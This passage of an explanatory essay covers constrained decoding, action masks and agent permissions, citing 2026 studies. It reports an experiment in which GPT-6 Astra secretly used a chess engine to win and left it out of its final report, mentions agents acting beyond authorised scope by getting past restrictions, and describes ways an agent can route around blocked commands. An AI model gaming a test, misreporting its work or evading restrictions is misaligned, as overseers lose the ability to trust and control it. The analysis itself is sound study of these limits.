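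The distortion arises because the model learned to write without the mask, just as the corridor agent learned its Q-values before the designer added a shield. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained models with the mask in place. It used two rewards, both computed by a frozen copy of the model: one for how probable the output was given the input, and one for how well the copy could reconstruct the input from the output. On three tasks, including translation into a written notation for sign language, scores were on average 9.8 points higher than with masking alone. Training with only one of the rewards could make the model worse than it was before training.

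Tuccio and colleagues sampled with the mask but deliberately computed the gradient without it, an approach Huang and Ontañón call naive masking. Rescaling the probabilities after masking can make a valid text look probable even if some of its tokens were very unlikely before masking. The unmasked probabilities preserve that information.

### What a format costs in accuracy

Models often answer less accurately when they have to use a fixed format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured how much of this loss came from the prompt and how much from the mask. They tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic questions in four formats. Asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The mask also raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%.

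The model recovered most of the lost accuracy when it answered freely and then put the answer into the required format in a second step. Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points in mathematics when a mask enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would now solve the problem.

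Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reach a more favourable verdict on masks. They compared masked and unmasked models with the same prompt and the same required format, and the masked ones did as well or better. They also prove that, for a given prompt and reasoning, a mask can't make a valid answer less likely. If Zₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t, the masked probability of a valid answer y is

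P(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T),

and no Z can exceed 1.

This doesn't contradict Park and colleagues, because one result compares masking with using no mask and the other compares it with discarding invalid texts. Suppose B is the correct answer in the earlier example. The model produces it 10% of the time with or without a mask, so masking does no harm. Discarding invalid texts would raise B's share to 92%, whereas masking gives all their probability to A.

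The proof also assumes that the mask permits the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues gained most from restrictions that follow from the question, such as allowing only whole numbers from 0 to 999 in a mathematics competition where every answer is in that range. They also forced the model to begin its reasoning with "Let's think step by step", which is advice on how to reach an answer rather than part of the objective. This usually helped, but it lowered one model's score on the competition problems by 6.6%.

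A restriction can also prevent a model from reasoning before it answers. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, on hard mathematics problems and forced it to answer through a function call, the structured request that agents use to operate tools. Accuracy fell to 10% because the model wrote the call without reasoning first.

In code generation, masks may matter less as models improve. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a mask matching the target programming language helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one.

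### Listing the permitted moves in the prompt

A mask can also be written in words. In February 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, introduced verbalised action masking and tested it on chess. The prompt gives the position and a list of permitted moves, and the model reasons and then names one move. A program checks the answer against the list, M, and assigns the reward

r(s, a) if a is in M, and −P otherwise,

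where P is a fixed penalty. An answer outside the list also ends the run.

This penalizes invalid actions rather than masking them, and such penalties failed on the larger maps in µRTS. Chess is much easier because a position usually has a few dozen legal moves instead of millions of possible commands, and the prompt lists the moves that avoid the penalty.

The list can also direct exploration. Zhang and colleagues trained their models with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all eight answers in a group name the same move, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. So when no answer names the move that the chess engine Stockfish rates best, the program removes the moves the model named from the list and prompts the model again.

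Suppose a position has 30 legal moves and the model names five new ones each round without finding the best. The list then has 30, 25, 20 and 15 moves in the four rounds that Zhang and colleagues allowed. The best move is always on the list, because the process stops once the model names it. Even random guesses would therefore be twice as likely to find it in the last round as in the first.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on 10,000 new puzzles. At both sizes, the models trained with shrinking lists solved more puzzles than those trained with ordinary GRPO on the same positions, and the smaller model with shrinking lists beat the larger one without them. In full games against a weak setting of Stockfish, the models trained with shrinking lists also made moves that weakened their position less on average, as measured by a stronger setting.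 This result is harder to interpret, because these models trained on positions from games against the engine, while the ordinary GRPO models seem to have used a fixed set of positions. Zhang and colleagues also found that training on games improves full-game play, while training on the fixed set improves puzzle scores.

### Limits that are stated and limits that are enforced

The list in the chess prompt limits the model only if the model understands and follows it, and training with a penalty makes that more likely. A token mask enforces a limit regardless of what the model would otherwise have written.

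Tools and permissions can also enforce limits on an agent built on a language model. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a search engine or a file editor, and an ordinary program carries it out. If that program has no tool for sending email, the agent can't send email through a tool request. If the agent's account can only read a database, the database will reject a request to delete records, however the agent phrases it. By contrast, an instruction such as "do not change the database" leaves the agent able to change it.

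A small experiment from November 2026 shows how much a stated limit can depend on its wording. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test by Dean Valentine in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program. The prompt said that the test would measure "your ability" at chess and that only a win would score. A chess engine was available on the same machine. Astra used it in all 20 runs, won 19 games and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

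Hoang then added a file that defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Neither the prompt nor the file mentioned the engine. In five runs with this definition, Astra read the file, never used the engine and lost every game.

With only five runs, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no use even if Astra still used the engine 45% of the time. Hoang then tried 41 shorter wordings and tested the five most promising in ten new runs each. Astra used the engine in none of the ten runs with three of the wordings, in one run with "your own reasoning" in the prompt itself, and in three runs with a definition that said only "Your own knowledge." These runs make it more likely that the wording caused the change, but this is one person's forum post about one model and one task, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment.

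Hoang argues that in the original result the model failed to infer an unstated rule rather than choosing to break a known one, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long replies that this distinction doesn't help users much. An experimenter can try 41 wordings to see which one works, but someone who gives an agent real work has to know beforehand that it will do what they meant.

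Removing the engine from the machine would have worked whatever the wording, but it would have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to see whether the model would hold back.

### Why masks suit open-ended agents badly

Zhang and colleagues call chess an ideal testbed because a program can list every legal move and check each one exactly. This isn't feasible for an agent that writes its own commands, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ possible commands of 50 tokens. A grammar can separate valid commands from invalid ones without listing them, but only by their form, so a command that deletes a customer's records is as valid as one that deletes a temporary file.

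The problem of the letter inside the newspaper is also much worse with language, because an agent can reach the same outcome in many ways. If the designer blocks the command for deleting a file, the agent can overwrite the file with an empty one or write a short program that deletes it. Nguyen and colleagues mention banning certain words as a possible use of masks, but a language model can still express the same thing in other words. A shield would need a model of everything the agent's commands might do, and no such model exists for the open internet.

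Whether an action is acceptable also depends on information that the program enforcing the mask may not have. Using the chess engine was wrong in Hoang's test because the test was about the model's own play. If a user had asked for the best move in a difficult position, using the engine would have been sensible. The command and the machine could be identical in both cases, so the program would need information about why the user wanted the move to block one and allow the other.

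A defender of masks can reply that the designer only has to list the few tools the job requires and withhold the rest, not list every bad action. An agent that can only read one folder and write to one document can't empty a bank account, however inventive it is, because it has no other tools for acting on the outside world. A short tool list therefore limits the damage even from problems the designer didn't foresee.

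This is a good argument for short lists of tools, but the number of tools is a poor measure of what an agent can do. A single tool that runs any program the agent writes may give it more power than fifty narrow ones. Tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read private files and send messages can leak the files. Restrictions also fail if the agent can get around them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published reports of their own agents acting outside their authorised scope, in some cases by getting past technical restrictions.

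The shortest lists of permitted actions also rule out much of the work that people want agents to do. An agent that repairs software usually has to run programs, and one that arranges travel has to spend money. The designer can narrow these permissions, for example by giving the first agent a copy of the software to work on and the second a spending limit of 500 dollars. The limit caps the possible loss, but the agent can still spend the full 500 dollars on a flight to the wrong city.
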